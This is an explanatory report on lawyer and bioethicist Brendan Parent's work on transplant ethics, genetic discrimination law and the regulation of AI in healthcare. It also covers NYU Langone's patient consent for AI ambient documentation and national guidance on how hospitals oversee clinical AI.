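# Brendan Parent on law, ethics and regulation of AI in healthcare

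## Who is Brendan Parent, and what has he said about AI in healthcare?

Brendan Parent is an American lawyer and bioethicist who directs the Section of Medical Ethics at NYU Langone Health, a large academic hospital system in New York City. He is also an associate professor in its departments of population health and surgery. Most of his work concerns organ transplantation: how donors consent, how to share out scarce organs, and whether surgeons should put animal organs into people. He lists the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare among his newer research interests and, according to recent biographies, leads grant-funded work on it.

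Web searches found no article by Parent that is clearly about AI, no talk, interview, op-ed or course on the subject, and no public description of the grant. His public statements about AI amount to a few lines in biographies and on a faculty profile, which give some idea of when AI became part of his work and in what form.

### Training and career

Parent grew up in California and earned a bachelor's degree in bioethics, a major he designed himself, at UC Santa Cruz. In an early 2023 interview with the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, which runs training for the transplant field, he said he had been studying biology and philosophy when he found a bioethics class that the heads of philosophy and biochemistry taught together. After college he became a certified motorcycle mechanic, tended bar and tried television. He thought about medical school until a friend told him he had "crippling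 empathy", and he agreed. He then applied only to law schools with bioethics programs, and graduated from Georgetown in 2012.

Parent became interested in transplantation as a student, while working at the bioethics department of the National Institutes of Health in 2011. He said in the interview that elsewhere in medicine, a doctor's duty is to give the patient the best care. A transplant team cannot do that for everyone because there are too few organs, so it has to decide who will not get one.

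In 2012 he began a one-year fellowship with the New York Task Force on Life and the Law, a group of doctors, nurses, scientists, lawyers, social workers and theologians that advises the state's health department and legislature. He helped write guidelines on how hospitals should allocate ventilators in a pandemic. He saw the work as an interesting thought experiment at the time. By his account, the guidelines became one of the few cornerstones of triage during COVID-19.

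He then became the first Rudin postdoctoral fellow in medical ethics at NYU, where he worked on the law of face, hand and uterus transplants. But Robert Swidler, a health lawyer who knew him through the state bar, wrote in the New York State Bar Association's *Health Law Journal* (2017) that Parent held the NYU fellowship before becoming special legal adviser to the Task Force. Parent may have worked for the Task Force twice. His NYU Langone Health faculty profile, *Brendan Parent*, lists both fellowships without dates.

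Parent's connection to NYU began when he emailed Arthur Caplan, a well-known bioethicist who was moving there to start a new program. Parent told Caplan he wanted to be him one day and asked how. Caplan had no job to offer, but showed him ten projects and asked which ones interested him. Parent picked two, one on organ donation and face transplants, and they have worked together ever since, including on a 2016 book about the ethics of sport. By 2017 Parent was running applied health programs at NYU's School of Professional Studies. In 2020 he became director of transplant ethics and policy research at the medical school.

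He now heads the group that Caplan founded. In February 2026, NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Faculty & Staff* listed him as section director, director of transplant ethics and policy research, and associate professor in both departments. The most recent biography, Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Brendan Parent*, gives the same roles as of July 2026 and adds that he is an elected fellow of The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute.

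Parent no longer holds his two posts at the New York State Bar Association, although NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Members* still listed him in February 2026 as chair of the association's Ethical Issues in Health Care Committee and editor-in-chief of its *Health Law Journal*. Cassandra DiNova, who succeeded him as editor, wrote a farewell to him in the *Health Law Journal* (2022) after he had edited it for about five years, and referred to his time as committee chair in the past tense. In November 2026 the association's *Health Law Section* listed DiNova as editor, and the association listed Roshni D. Persaud, who teaches law at Hofstra University, as the committee's chair.

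DiNova credits Parent with starting peer review at the journal and creating special issues, including one for young lawyers. As committee chair in 2017, he also helped organize an effort to reform Article 17-A, New York's guardianship statute for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The law allowed a guardian to gain nearly total authority over a person based on a medical diagnosis, without requiring a hearing or a lawyer for that person.

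### The terms of the subject

Two terms are useful for describing Parent's interest in regulating AI in healthcare. *Clinical AI* is software that learns from data and that clinicians use in patient care, for example to predict risk, read images or draft notes. *AI governance* is a hospital's process for approving, monitoring and withdrawing such tools.

*Informed consent* is a patient's voluntary agreement to care or research after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision. *Disclosure* means telling patients that AI is used in their care, whether or not anyone asks their permission. A hospital that posts a notice about its AI tools has made a disclosure but has not obtained consent.

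An *institutional review board* (IRB) is the committee that must approve research on human subjects at an institution. *Quality improvement*, meaning work to improve an institution's own care, usually falls outside the rules for human-subjects research. The same AI software may therefore need a board's approval when a scientist studies it but not when a hospital adopts it to improve care.

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Savulescu, Giubilini and colleagues, 2024) reviews the now fairly standard ethical concerns about trust, responsibility, discrimination, privacy, autonomy, and benefit and harm. Ellison B. Weiner of Dartmouth College, interviewed for *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use*, wants ethicists to concentrate on technologies that have not yet been thoroughly reviewed. Her examples include image-reading tools that learn bias from skewed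 data, and insurers' algorithms that may deny coverage for treatment a doctor thinks necessary. Parent, a lawyer who has spent a decade working on consent and allocation, has experience relevant to these concerns.

### AI in his own account of his work

By May 2024, Parent's standard biography mentioned AI, though not prominently. The version published with the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's panel on organ recovery, *Setting Up an NRP Program*, describes him as leading grants on only one subject, the ethics and regulation of transplant research. AI appears at the end of a list of his other current work, as "big data and artificial intelligence in health research". The National Kidney Foundation, which he advises, has published nearly the same text, so Parent or his office presumably supplied it.

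AI had become more prominent by the time of Nemours' *Brendan Parent, JD*, a biography on the children's health system's education site with financial disclosures dated June 2025. It lists him as principal investigator (the researcher who leads a funded project) on "nonprofit and government funded grants" for transplant research, AI in healthcare, and the replacement of animals in research. The Alliance's 2026 biography lists the same three subjects and describes him as directing "millions of grant dollars".

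The wording also changed, from AI in health research to AI in healthcare. If deliberate, the change is substantial. AI in research mostly raises questions about data, privacy and IRBs, which fits the older interest in genetic datasets that Parent describes on his NYU profile. AI in healthcare also raises questions about hospital governance and what doctors tell their patients. But people revise biographies in a hurry, so such a small change in wording is weak evidence of a new focus.

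The NYU profile is the only one of these texts in the first person, so it is the closest to a direct statement from him. In it he describes his "more recent research" as covering the ethics and policy of gender-affirming care, along with "regulation of big data and artificial intelligence in health care settings". His keywords also include "Policy Governing Artificial Intelligence in Health Care". He does not specify there which AI tools he has in mind, whether he thinks current rules are too weak or too strict, or who he thinks should write them.

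As of April 2026, AI is not on the research list in NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics*, the page for Parent's section. The list includes vaccine policy, clinical trial design, end-of-life care and rationing. It also leaves out genetics and the replacement of animals in research, both of which Parent works on, so it is evidently incomplete and little can be inferred from the absence of AI. The section does promote a discussion of how AI is reshaping healthcare and ethics, but the speaker is Caplan.

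### The grant

Parent's leadership of funded AI research is the most concrete claim in the biographies and the hardest to check. General web searches found no funder, title, dates, amount, aims or collaborators. The searches did not cover grant databases, which would normally list a government award, so these details may be easy to find.

The "millions" in his biographies cover all three subjects, and transplantation, his main field, could account for most of the money. It is unclear whether any grant is for AI alone.

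The June 2025 disclosures list consulting for two organizations in the organ donation field, Procure OnDemand and LiveOn NY, and a grant from the biotechnology company United Therapeutics to study the ethics of replacing animal research. So a company funded work on at least one of his three subjects, despite the phrase about nonprofit and government funding. The disclosures list no AI company, which is some evidence that no AI vendor was paying for his work at that date, though a form about ties to companies might not include a foundation or government grant for AI.

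### Talks, press and teaching

His documented talks are about donation and death. He took part in a July 2025 webinar for the Alliance on how the law treats a person's own decision to donate, and the Alliance also lists him for an August 2024 session on working with Christian communities. Earlier webinars covered access to transplants for communities of color and the legal standard for determining death. His biographies mention coverage in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Guardian* and elsewhere, but searches found no press comment by him on AI.

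The New York State Bar Association's health lawyers have repeatedly taken up AI in healthcare. The first issue of its *Health Law Journal* under Parent's editorship, in winter 2017, carried two articles on the subject, one by Jason Chung and one by Wahida Bhuyan. As a new editor, Parent may not have commissioned either, and publishing them does not mean he agreed with them. His own contributions to the journal in 2021 were a co-written survey of health professionals about medical aid in dying and a co-written article on roadside testing for cannabis, according to the association's *Health Law Journal Index (1996-present)* (2020).

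More recently, the association's AI work has involved Jane Bello Burke, a partner at the law firm Hodgson Russ. She spoke at the health lawyers' fall conference in November 2025, in a session announced in Hodgson Russ' *AI in Healthcare*. Her journal article on clinical AI followed in April 2026 and is summarized in Hodgson Russ' *From Algorithm to Exam Room* (2026). Neither of the firm's notices mentions Parent.

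Parent served on the faculty of the School of Professional Studies, and the section he directs teaches medical ethics to medical and public health students and runs a bioethics program for high schools. Searches found no syllabus or course listing linking him to a class on AI. DiNova describes learning to edit from him while they worked on the young lawyers' issue.

### "The right questions"

AI doesn't come up in the 2023 interview, but Parent gives his fullest description there of what he thinks a bioethicist is for. He said that in his field "coming up with the right questions to ask is the most important thing", and that he then likes to let "the stakeholders come to their own decisions".

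He gave the loose example of normothermic regional perfusion, in which a surgical team uses a machine to restart blood flow to the organs inside a donor's body after death, so that more of them are fit to transplant. The procedure is highly controversial. Parent and Caplan helped write one of the first articles on its ethics in the United States, and Parent told the Alliance that he thought there was an ethical way to do it, with many caveats. He wanted more research, particularly on what donor families hear about the procedure and how they feel about it.

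So he does take positions, and the ventilator guidelines went further still by telling hospitals how to choose between patients. He said he cares most about "improving the position of those who are vulnerable and disadvantaged", and he called this the most important space for bioethicists today. Leaving a decision to the stakeholders does not by itself secure that, because vulnerable people often have the least say, and the interview does not resolve this tension.

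## What do his articles argue about regulating medical technology and health data?

None of Parent's articles with a known title is about AI. The citation index Exaly listed 38 of his papers up to early 2024, most of them on transplantation and the rest on subjects such as gene editing, guns, tuberculosis and COVID-19. His NYU Langone Health profile adds several from 2025 and 2026, but gives only their authors, journals and dates, not their titles.

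Searches did not turn up the titles of two of these articles. Parent wrote one with Jordan Liebman for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (July 2025). It could be about anything in medical ethics, including AI, so he may have published on that subject. He wrote the other with Baris Ata, Robert Montgomery, Yucel Naz Ozyoruk and Jesse Schold for *Transplantation* (September 2025), and given the journal, it is almost certainly about transplants.

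His other work does contain arguments about how law should treat new medical technology. The most developed of them concerns genetic data.

### Genetic data and the limits of GINA

In *Genetic discrimination* (2019), Carolyn Riley Chapman, Kripa Sanjay Mehta, Parent and Arthur Caplan asked whether American law still protects people as genetic tests get better at predicting disease. Chapman, a geneticist and bioethicist, led the paper and based it on her master's thesis, so it is better evidence of what Parent was willing to put his name to than of his own ideas.

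The main law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). It bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to decide whom to cover or what to charge. It also bars employers from using it in decisions about staff and, in most cases, from asking for it or buying it. Congress passed GINA before there was much discrimination to remedy. *The law of genetic privacy* (2019) explains that the purpose was to calm people's fears so that they would take genetic tests and join research.

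The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) has large gaps. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. It exempts employers with fewer than 15 staff, which leaves out at least a tenth of private-sector workers. It also stops protecting people at risk of a disease once they have it. Chapman and colleagues give the example of a man with a gene for early Alzheimer's disease, who would probably lose GINA's protection if a brain scan also showed the protein deposits typical of the disease.

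That example is one reason the authors expect technology to widen the gap. Doctors increasingly combine genetic tests with scans and blood markers, which can reveal a disease before the patient feels anything. As detection improves, people therefore lose GINA's protection sooner.

Better prediction also makes discrimination more profitable. About half of Americans had health insurance through an employer in 2017, and most of them were in plans where the employer itself paid the medical bills. According to figures the authors cite, 1.3% of people with employer insurance account for almost 20% of the spending. An employer that could identify those people in advance would have a strong financial reason not to hire them.

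The privacy rules under HIPAA, the federal health insurance and privacy law, apply only to healthcare providers, health plans, data clearinghouses and their business associates. They don't cover companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, or many health apps. The authors add that complete privacy may be unrealistic because analysts can now re-identify people from genetic data.

### A worked example: life insurance

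Suppose 2 in 100 people of a certain age will die during a 20-year life insurance policy that pays $250,000. Ignoring interest and overheads, the insurer must collect $5,000 from each customer to break even. A healthy customer then buys a genetic test online. Her polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, implies that her chance of dying in that period is 4 in 100, so she will cost the insurer $10,000 on average.

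An insurer that sees the score will want to charge her double. If insurers can't see the scores, people with bad ones may buy more insurance than everyone else, a problem known as adverse selection.

The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) stops health insurers and large enough employers from asking for a patient's polygenic risk score and using it, but it does not stop life insurers. Her state might help, since Chapman and colleagues counted 17 states with some protection in life insurance. However, *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic* notes that almost all the state laws in this area let insurers use genetic information that is convincingly linked to illness or death, so these laws protect her less as the score becomes more predictive.

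If the score then leads her to see a cardiologist, who finds narrowed arteries, she has a disease and GINA no longer applies. The Affordable Care Act then protects her health coverage. Since 2014, it has barred health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of existing conditions. The authors worried in 2019 that a lawsuit by Republican states would overturn the law, but the Supreme Court dismissed the suit in 2021.

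The paper names life insurance among GINA's most notable gaps but proposes no remedy, and its arguments do not easily support one. The authors oppose genetic pricing in health insurance because it would cut people off from healthcare, but a life insurance payout is not healthcare. They also argue that people took genetic tests relying on a legal promise, but GINA never covered life insurance.

Other governments have gone further. Canada has banned the practice since 2017, and British insurers have agreed since 2001 not to use predictive results, except for Huntington's disease on policies above £500,000. Florida has also introduced a ban, according to *Uninsurable because of a genetic test* (2024). *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* (2025) reports that several US states have passed or are considering such laws. *Cancer Genetic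 Predisposition and Clinical Applications* (2026) confirms that the federal gap remains.

### The remedy: strict for insurers, looser for employers

Chapman and colleagues want an absolute ban in health insurance. They compare healthcare to public education, where society pays more for children with disabilities because it thinks every child should have access. They would keep the Affordable Care Act's protections, but suggest a universal system might work even better, because for-profit insurers and employers who pay medical bills will always have a reason to avoid sick people.

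They are more permissive about employers' use of genetic tests. If a test could predict a seizure disorder with certainty, they think a transport company could ethically refuse to hire that person as a driver, as long as neither treatment nor a reasonable adjustment to the job would remove the danger. They would borrow a rule from disability law that lets employers exclude someone who poses a "direct threat" to safety. They also point out that GINA forbids even helpful uses of genetic information, such as adapting a job to a worker's sensitivities.

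The authors argue that any such exception would have to come from Congress after open debate, because millions of people have taken tests on the understanding that employers could not use the results. They say GINA itself created this obligation, and they rule out any exception that would let an employer save on healthcare costs.

The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law is stricter, saying that a disease someone may develop later has nothing to do with whether they can do the job now. It considered letting employers genetically screen applicants in some circumstances but found no evidence that they needed to. The paper also quotes Mark Rothstein, a critic of genetic screening at work, who called predictions of sudden adult illness "extremely speculative".

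The authors reply that it is odd for a society to spend heavily on genetic research while insisting that the research will never predict complex traits. This is a good reply for something like seizure risk, but it is weaker for intelligence or athletic ability, which they concede may remain unpredictable for the foreseeable future.

They also argue that employers should not get genetic information in the first place. Their best example is a 2015 case against Atlas, a warehouse company that had asked two workers for cheek swabs after someone left feces on the floor. Neither man's DNA matched. Atlas argued that GINA covers only information about disease risk, but the court disagreed, and a jury awarded the men $2.25 million.

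Workplace wellness programs are a weak point in the protection of genetic information, because they may ask employees for it if the employee agrees in writing and the employer never sees identifiable results. Some bills in Congress would have relaxed the second condition. Parent and his coauthors imagine an employer that legally learns of a worker's high genetic risk and then lays that person off during a slowdown. The layoff would be illegal if the risk was the reason, but the worker would struggle to prove that it was.

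The extent of genetic discrimination is disputed. One cited review found no successful federal claim between 2009 and 2018 for discrimination based on a genetic test result. In life insurance, Progress Educational Trust's *the strongest defence against genetic discrimination* finds substantial evidence of discrimination only for a few serious single-gene conditions, such as Huntington's disease. But fear of discrimination can itself be harmful, and *Polygenic risk scores in the clinic* cites evidence that it puts people off learning their own risks. That supports keeping GINA even if employers and insurers rarely break it, because the law's purpose was to reassure people.

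### Pig organs

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, could spread an animal infection from the patient to others. Doctors will therefore probably have to monitor relatives and close contacts as well as the patient. The monitoring may have to last for life, which conflicts with the usual right to withdraw from research at any time.

One proposed answer is a Ulysses contract, in which patients bind themselves in advance to something they may later want to stop. Daniel Hurst, Parent and others revisited the idea in a 2023 *Transplantation* article listed in NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Publications & Media*.

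Parent's main article on the oversight of xenotransplantation is "Promoting Safety, Transparency, and Quality in Xenotransplantation" (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2022). "Next Steps for Clinical Xenotransplantation in the United States" (2023), which he wrote with Tamar Schiff and colleagues, proposed prerequisites for safe and ethical human trials. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first kidney and liver xenotransplant trials in 2025.

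Parent writes about xenotransplantation as a participant. He co-authored the 2022 report on two pig kidney transplants at NYU, as well as *Next steps for the xenotransplantation of pig organs into humans* (Montgomery, Mehta, Parent and colleagues, 2022), which discusses where the field should go from there. Robert Montgomery, the first author, is the surgeon who led the NYU transplants. United Therapeutics, which develops pig organs for transplant, has funded Parent's work on replacing animal research. Parent is therefore close to the people his proposals would regulate, though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

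His co-authors on an October 2025 article in the *American Journal of Transplantation* include three patients who received pig kidneys, Towana Looney, Timothy Andrews and William Stewart. This fits his view that bioethicists should involve the people a decision affects.

Transparency has become harder since the 2022 article. *Xenotransplantation Literature Update* (2026) reports that research teams now disclose much less about ongoing cases because the standards for formal trials require them to limit disclosure. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (2026) describes how about forty experts from fourteen countries spent 18 months revising international guidance, covering infection, trial design, ethics and law.

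Some critics reject animal-to-human organ transplants altogether, for a reason that better oversight would not address. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Organ Transplants From Different Species Risky and Costly, New Paper Argues* (2025) promotes an article whose authors, some of them from NYU's own medical school, say that pig organs are not a viable solution to the organ shortage.

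### Research on the dead

The two patients in the 2022 NYU report were brain-dead, and ventilators kept their bodies functioning during the experiment. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person, so an institutional review board may have no authority over research on the dead. Yet the family has an interest in what happens. If surgeons transplant organs from a dead donor who was given an experimental treatment, the living recipients may also bear some of the risk.

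*Addressing ethical confusion in deceased donation and transplantation research* (2021) called for guidance written specifically for this research. Parent wrote it with Dominique Martin, Antonia Cronin and five others, in a group drawn from five countries. His own 2022 article on research involving the newly deceased offers, according to its subtitle, an "ethical justification and guidelines". He typically defends the research and proposes rules for it together.

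The INTEGRITY Project, which the European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) leads with two other transplant bodies, later released draft international guidelines for public comment until the end of October 2025. ESOT now offers the guidelines for download. Users are meant to adapt the eight core principles to local settings and apply them alongside existing research ethics rules. Martin leads the project. It is unclear whether Parent took part.

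The guidelines come from professional societies, so they can be specific and apply across borders, but they are not legally binding. ESOT encourages people to share them with research ethics committees and organ donation agencies, which would have to adopt the guidelines for them to have much effect.

### When does old law cover a new practice?

Parent does not always ask for new rules. Normothermic regional perfusion is a procedure that restarts blood flow inside a donor's body after death, and the dispute over it is partly about whether existing law allows it. American law generally treats people as dead when their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or when their whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning. Critics say that if a surgical team can restart the circulation, it had not irreversibly stopped.

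Alexandra Glazier and Alexander Capron argued in the *American Journal of Transplantation* in 2022 that the procedure and the legal standards for death "are not aligned". Parent argued in the same journal that year that the procedure "is consistent with US legal standards for determining death". He also wrote a response to the American College of Physicians, which had objected to the procedure.

In its ethics paper, the national transplant network (OPTN, 2023) says that doctors must not violate the duty to do no harm, even if the procedure would yield better results overall, and calls for consistent and transparent protocols. *Neither Ethical nor Prudent* (2024), whose authors include James Bernat and David Magnus, recommends against the procedure altogether. Parent has said there is an ethical way to do it, with many caveats, which is closer to the network's position than to theirs.

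### Trust in rules about scarce care

Parent's 2021 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, "Mistrust and inconsistency during COVID-19", is about guidelines that give healthcare workers priority over other patients when care is scarce. There are reasonable arguments for this, such as that a doctor who recovers can treat others. But hospitals write these guidelines, so people may suspect them of favoring their own staff. If hospitals also apply different rules, a patient's chances of getting care depend on which hospital they are taken to.

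Several of his other titles support patients whom the rules leave out. One says transplant programs should "augment social support" for patients who lack it instead of penalizing them. Another calls for justice for transplant candidates with mood and psychotic disorders. With Beth Richter and Bonnie Lonze, he argued for wider access to organs from donors with hepatitis C, which doctors can now treat.

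### What the articles have in common

In most of this work, Parent and his co-authors accept a new technology and propose conditions for its use. They treat consent as a promise that later users of the data or the body must keep. They are less specific about enforcement, except in the genetics paper, which discusses statutes and court cases.

Searches found no place where Parent applies these arguments to AI, so any comparison is speculative. The genetics paper would apply most easily. Insurers or employers could be tempted to use software that predicts disease from ordinary medical records, just as they could be tempted to use a genetic test, and GINA would not cover the prediction unless it drew on genetic information such as family history. Prerequisites like those he proposed for pig organ trials would apply less well because, as Liao and Blumenthal-Barby point out in *AI Ethics 2.0*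 (2026), a hospital cannot govern a continuously updating AI system with a single approval at the start.

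## How is AI overseen at his hospital, and what are patients told?

Parent's colleagues at NYU Langone have studied how hospitals oversee AI and how doctors ask patients' permission to use it. Parent did not co-author that research or the related national guidance and ethical arguments, but the work shows the ethical and policy problems at the institution where he directs medical ethics.

### Asking permission to record a visit

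The most detailed evidence is about ambient documentation, in which AI records a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note from the audio. NYU Langone's policy requires clinicians to get the patient's verbal consent at the start of each visit. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) examines how this worked in an early pilot.

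In 2024, the researchers emailed 34 clinicians from the pilot. Eighteen agreed to let an observer watch them ask for consent and to be interviewed afterwards. The researchers recruited patients separately through a commercial research app, and paid 103 NYU Langone patients who reported experience with the tool $30 each to complete an hour-long survey.

Most of the patients (74.8%) were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, but 59% did not want the vendor to have their data. More patients accepted AI for writing routine notes (63%) than for reasoning about treatment (43%) or for diagnosis (30%). When asked about recorded visits, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity.

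Patients were much less willing to consent when they were told more about the tool. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) consented after a brief description, and 57 (55.3%) did after a longer one covering AI features, data storage and corporate involvement. Lawrence and colleagues do not specify whether these were real decisions, but the patients were probably answering a hypothetical survey question, since the same 103 people responded to both samples of consent wording.

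Patients seem to refuse much less often in practice than in the survey. The paper cites a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when Kaiser used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. Those patients may have heard less about where the audio went. Refusing is also easier in a survey than in an exam room. As one NYU doctor put it, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

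These answers are hypothetical, but if about a third of the people who would agree after a brief explanation would change their minds after a longer one, the brief explanation is not getting their informed consent. That drop in agreement also gives any hospital that wants doctors to adopt the tool a reason to keep the explanation short.

Many of the clinicians could not have given the longer explanation anyway, because they were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. Some relied on a "gut feeling" and did not use the tool with patients they thought would dislike it. One skipped it for a man with a heavy accent, who had asked whether it would understand him. Another said three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the tool did not support.

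Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking patients for consent to recording both before the visit, through the front desk or online patient portal, and again in the room. They would also keep this consent separate from the general treatment consent form. Patients would have to opt in, and might agree to recording for routine visits but not for mental health visits. Some of the doctors did not want to be involved. One called consent plus an explanation "a waste of time" in a short visit, and another thought that asking made patients suspicious.

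The sample probably understates the difficulties. All the participants spoke English, more than 80% of the patients had finished college, and nearly half had household incomes of at least $100,000. People who answer surveys on an app may also be unusually relaxed about technology. The researchers looked for patients who had experience with the tool, which probably left out most of those who had refused it.

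The project did not need an institutional review board's approval. The team expected clinicians to test the software and give feedback that would help NYU Langone improve its use. This met the medical school's definition of quality improvement, so the school did not count the project as human-subjects research, and the team completed a self-attestation instead. Patients still agreed to the recordings and, separately, to the survey. However, the project was close to research, because much of the published study's value is in what other hospitals can learn from it.

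### Who checks the software afterwards?

One patient in the NYU survey trusted the hospital to use only technology that was "tested rigorously and approved by the board, lawyers, compliance specialists". Kellie Owens, an NYU medical ethics researcher and co-author of the consent study, has found reasons to doubt that hospitals generally check tools well once they are in use.

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025). Ten worked in clinical informatics (the management of medical data and software), and the rest were clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in AI law or ethics. All but two came from across the United States, so the results describe the field and not NYU Langone in particular.

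Nearly all the interviewees knew that AI models tend to get worse with time, a problem known as drift. A model learns from past data, and its predictions can fail when the hospital buys a new scanner, treats different patients or changes its treatment guidelines. Yet none of them described a well-resourced system for catching drift, even at large academic centers. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each tool once a year.

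Errors can be hard to spot without such a system. One computer scientist had worked at an institution where the lab system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. An informaticist imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might see it fail, and another might see it fail months later, but each would assume it was an isolated error.

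The interviewees were often unsure who should check the AI and tended to suggest someone else, which is the "responsibility vacuum" of the paper's title. A machine learning researcher thought the checking was not a researcher's job, and doubted that overloaded hospital IT teams could do it either. Hospitals often count on the doctor to catch mistakes, which a legal expert compared to taking everyone off a soccer field except the goalie.

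Owens and colleagues also call some of the neglect "strategic ignorance", because a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. The interviews are better evidence of the neglect than of this motive. Interviewees admitted ignoring known problems for fear of being "left behind", but they also described staff shortages, turnover and a lack of agreed measures, which would produce much the same neglect even if nobody wanted to stay ignorant. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using 21 people's accounts of their own field.

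Owens is also trying to fix the problem at NYU Langone, where, according to a Fordham University biography, she is in charge of creating a checklist for responsible AI and a system of AI governance. Searches found no public description of what the checklist covers, how often the hospital rechecks its tools or who can withdraw one. Those details matter because her own research suggests that a checklist for new tools would not be enough unless someone is responsible for monitoring them later.

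### Who sets the rules?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, but leaves much of the field to hospitals. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on automated tools that work without a physician involved, and that covering all healthcare AI would take a much larger budget. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift.

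I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and one of the three authors, said in the Harvard Gazette (*AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*) that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI. Ambient documentation probably falls outside the FDA's focus because a clinician reviews the draft note.

New York's eavesdropping law generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant agrees, and that can be the doctor. The requirement to ask patients for consent at NYU Langone comes from the hospital's own policy.

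The main national guidance comes from two private bodies: the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. Owens has a small connection to CHAI. *Responsible AI Guide* (Economou, Elmore and colleagues, 2025) lists her in the fairness workgroup for an earlier CHAI document.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and CHAI released *Guidance on the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. They want each hospital to set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, involve someone with suitable technical expertise, and report regularly to the board. They also want hospitals to protect patient data, train staff, check tools for bias before and after launch, and report safety problems confidentially to an independent organization.

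The guidance on drift is close to what Owens's interviewees wanted. Under it, hospitals should name who is responsible for monitoring and discuss the vendor's share of the work during contract negotiations. They should check tools more often the closer the tools are to decisions about care, and documentation tools need only periodic checks. Periodic checks are sensible for scheduling software but may be too relaxed for ambient documentation, because other doctors rely on the notes. One NYU doctor reported that the ambient documentation tool had given a patient a diagnosis the doctor did not think he had.

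The guidance is voluntary. Hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers, but the Joint Commission had not made any of it a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. Judges may still use the guidance to decide what counts as reasonable care, and a doctor sued by a patient might cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool.

In 2026 CHAI published playbooks on how to carry out the guidance, and on June 1 the Joint Commission (2026) launched a certification based on it. The certification is also voluntary. It covers how an organization manages AI and does not certify products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. By late July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a network in neighboring New Jersey, had become the first in the country to earn it, according to its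 announcement, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026).

### Can small hospitals comply?

Cohen likes most of the guidance but thinks many hospitals could not follow it. People at large hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect small hospitals to buy ready-made software and trust the vendor. Among hospitals that already use AI, 61% had tested its accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested it for bias.

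If the rules cost too much to follow, poorer hospitals may have to do without AI, even though they might gain the most from it. Cohen adds that developers may train these models on data from patients across the country, many of whom would then never benefit.

He and his co-authors suggest doing much of the evaluation once, centrally, and sharing the results, rather than changing the guidance line by line. They compare this to the licensing of doctors, where a hospital relies on the state to establish that a physician is competent and does not repeat the whole assessment itself. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms in this way. The Biden administration supported the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. One concern is that CHAI, with so much industry involvement, could entrench the dominant vendors and effectively become a regulator.

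The Joint Commission and CHAI tried to limit the burden by telling hospitals to use existing safety and quality teams where possible and to scale monitoring to the risk. They also allow vendors to supply some of the monitoring. A small hospital with one documentation tool would presumably need far less than $300,000 of vetting, but one that wanted AI to help read scans would have a harder time.

Cohen acknowledges that central evaluation also has a limit, since the same software can perform very differently in two hospitals because of their staff, training and resources. One of Owens's interviewees suggested copying the federal rules for medical laboratories, under which a hospital must still check an approved test locally and appoint a director who is responsible for it. This would combine Cohen's central review with a named person to fill the responsibility vacuum. Hospitals would still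 have to do local checks, but these would take much less work if they only had to confirm someone else's results.

### Should doctors tell patients about AI?

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". Cohen considers this a strong position, but he and his co-authors note that these qualifiers leave hard questions unanswered. Doctors do not ask permission to use each scalpel, and it is unclear whether every radiology report should include a notice about AI.

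*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) offers a way to decide whether to tell patients about AI. Informed consent law requires doctors to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and surveys suggest that the use of AI matters to many people. In one survey, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. In another, 63% of respondents said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

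Yet Mello and her colleagues do not want doctors to disclose every tool, because that could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to a summary by the Greenwall Foundation. They propose deciding case by case, based on the risk of physical harm and whether the patient can do anything useful with the information. Depending on these two factors, they say, the hospital should ask for permission, tell the patient without asking, or do neither.

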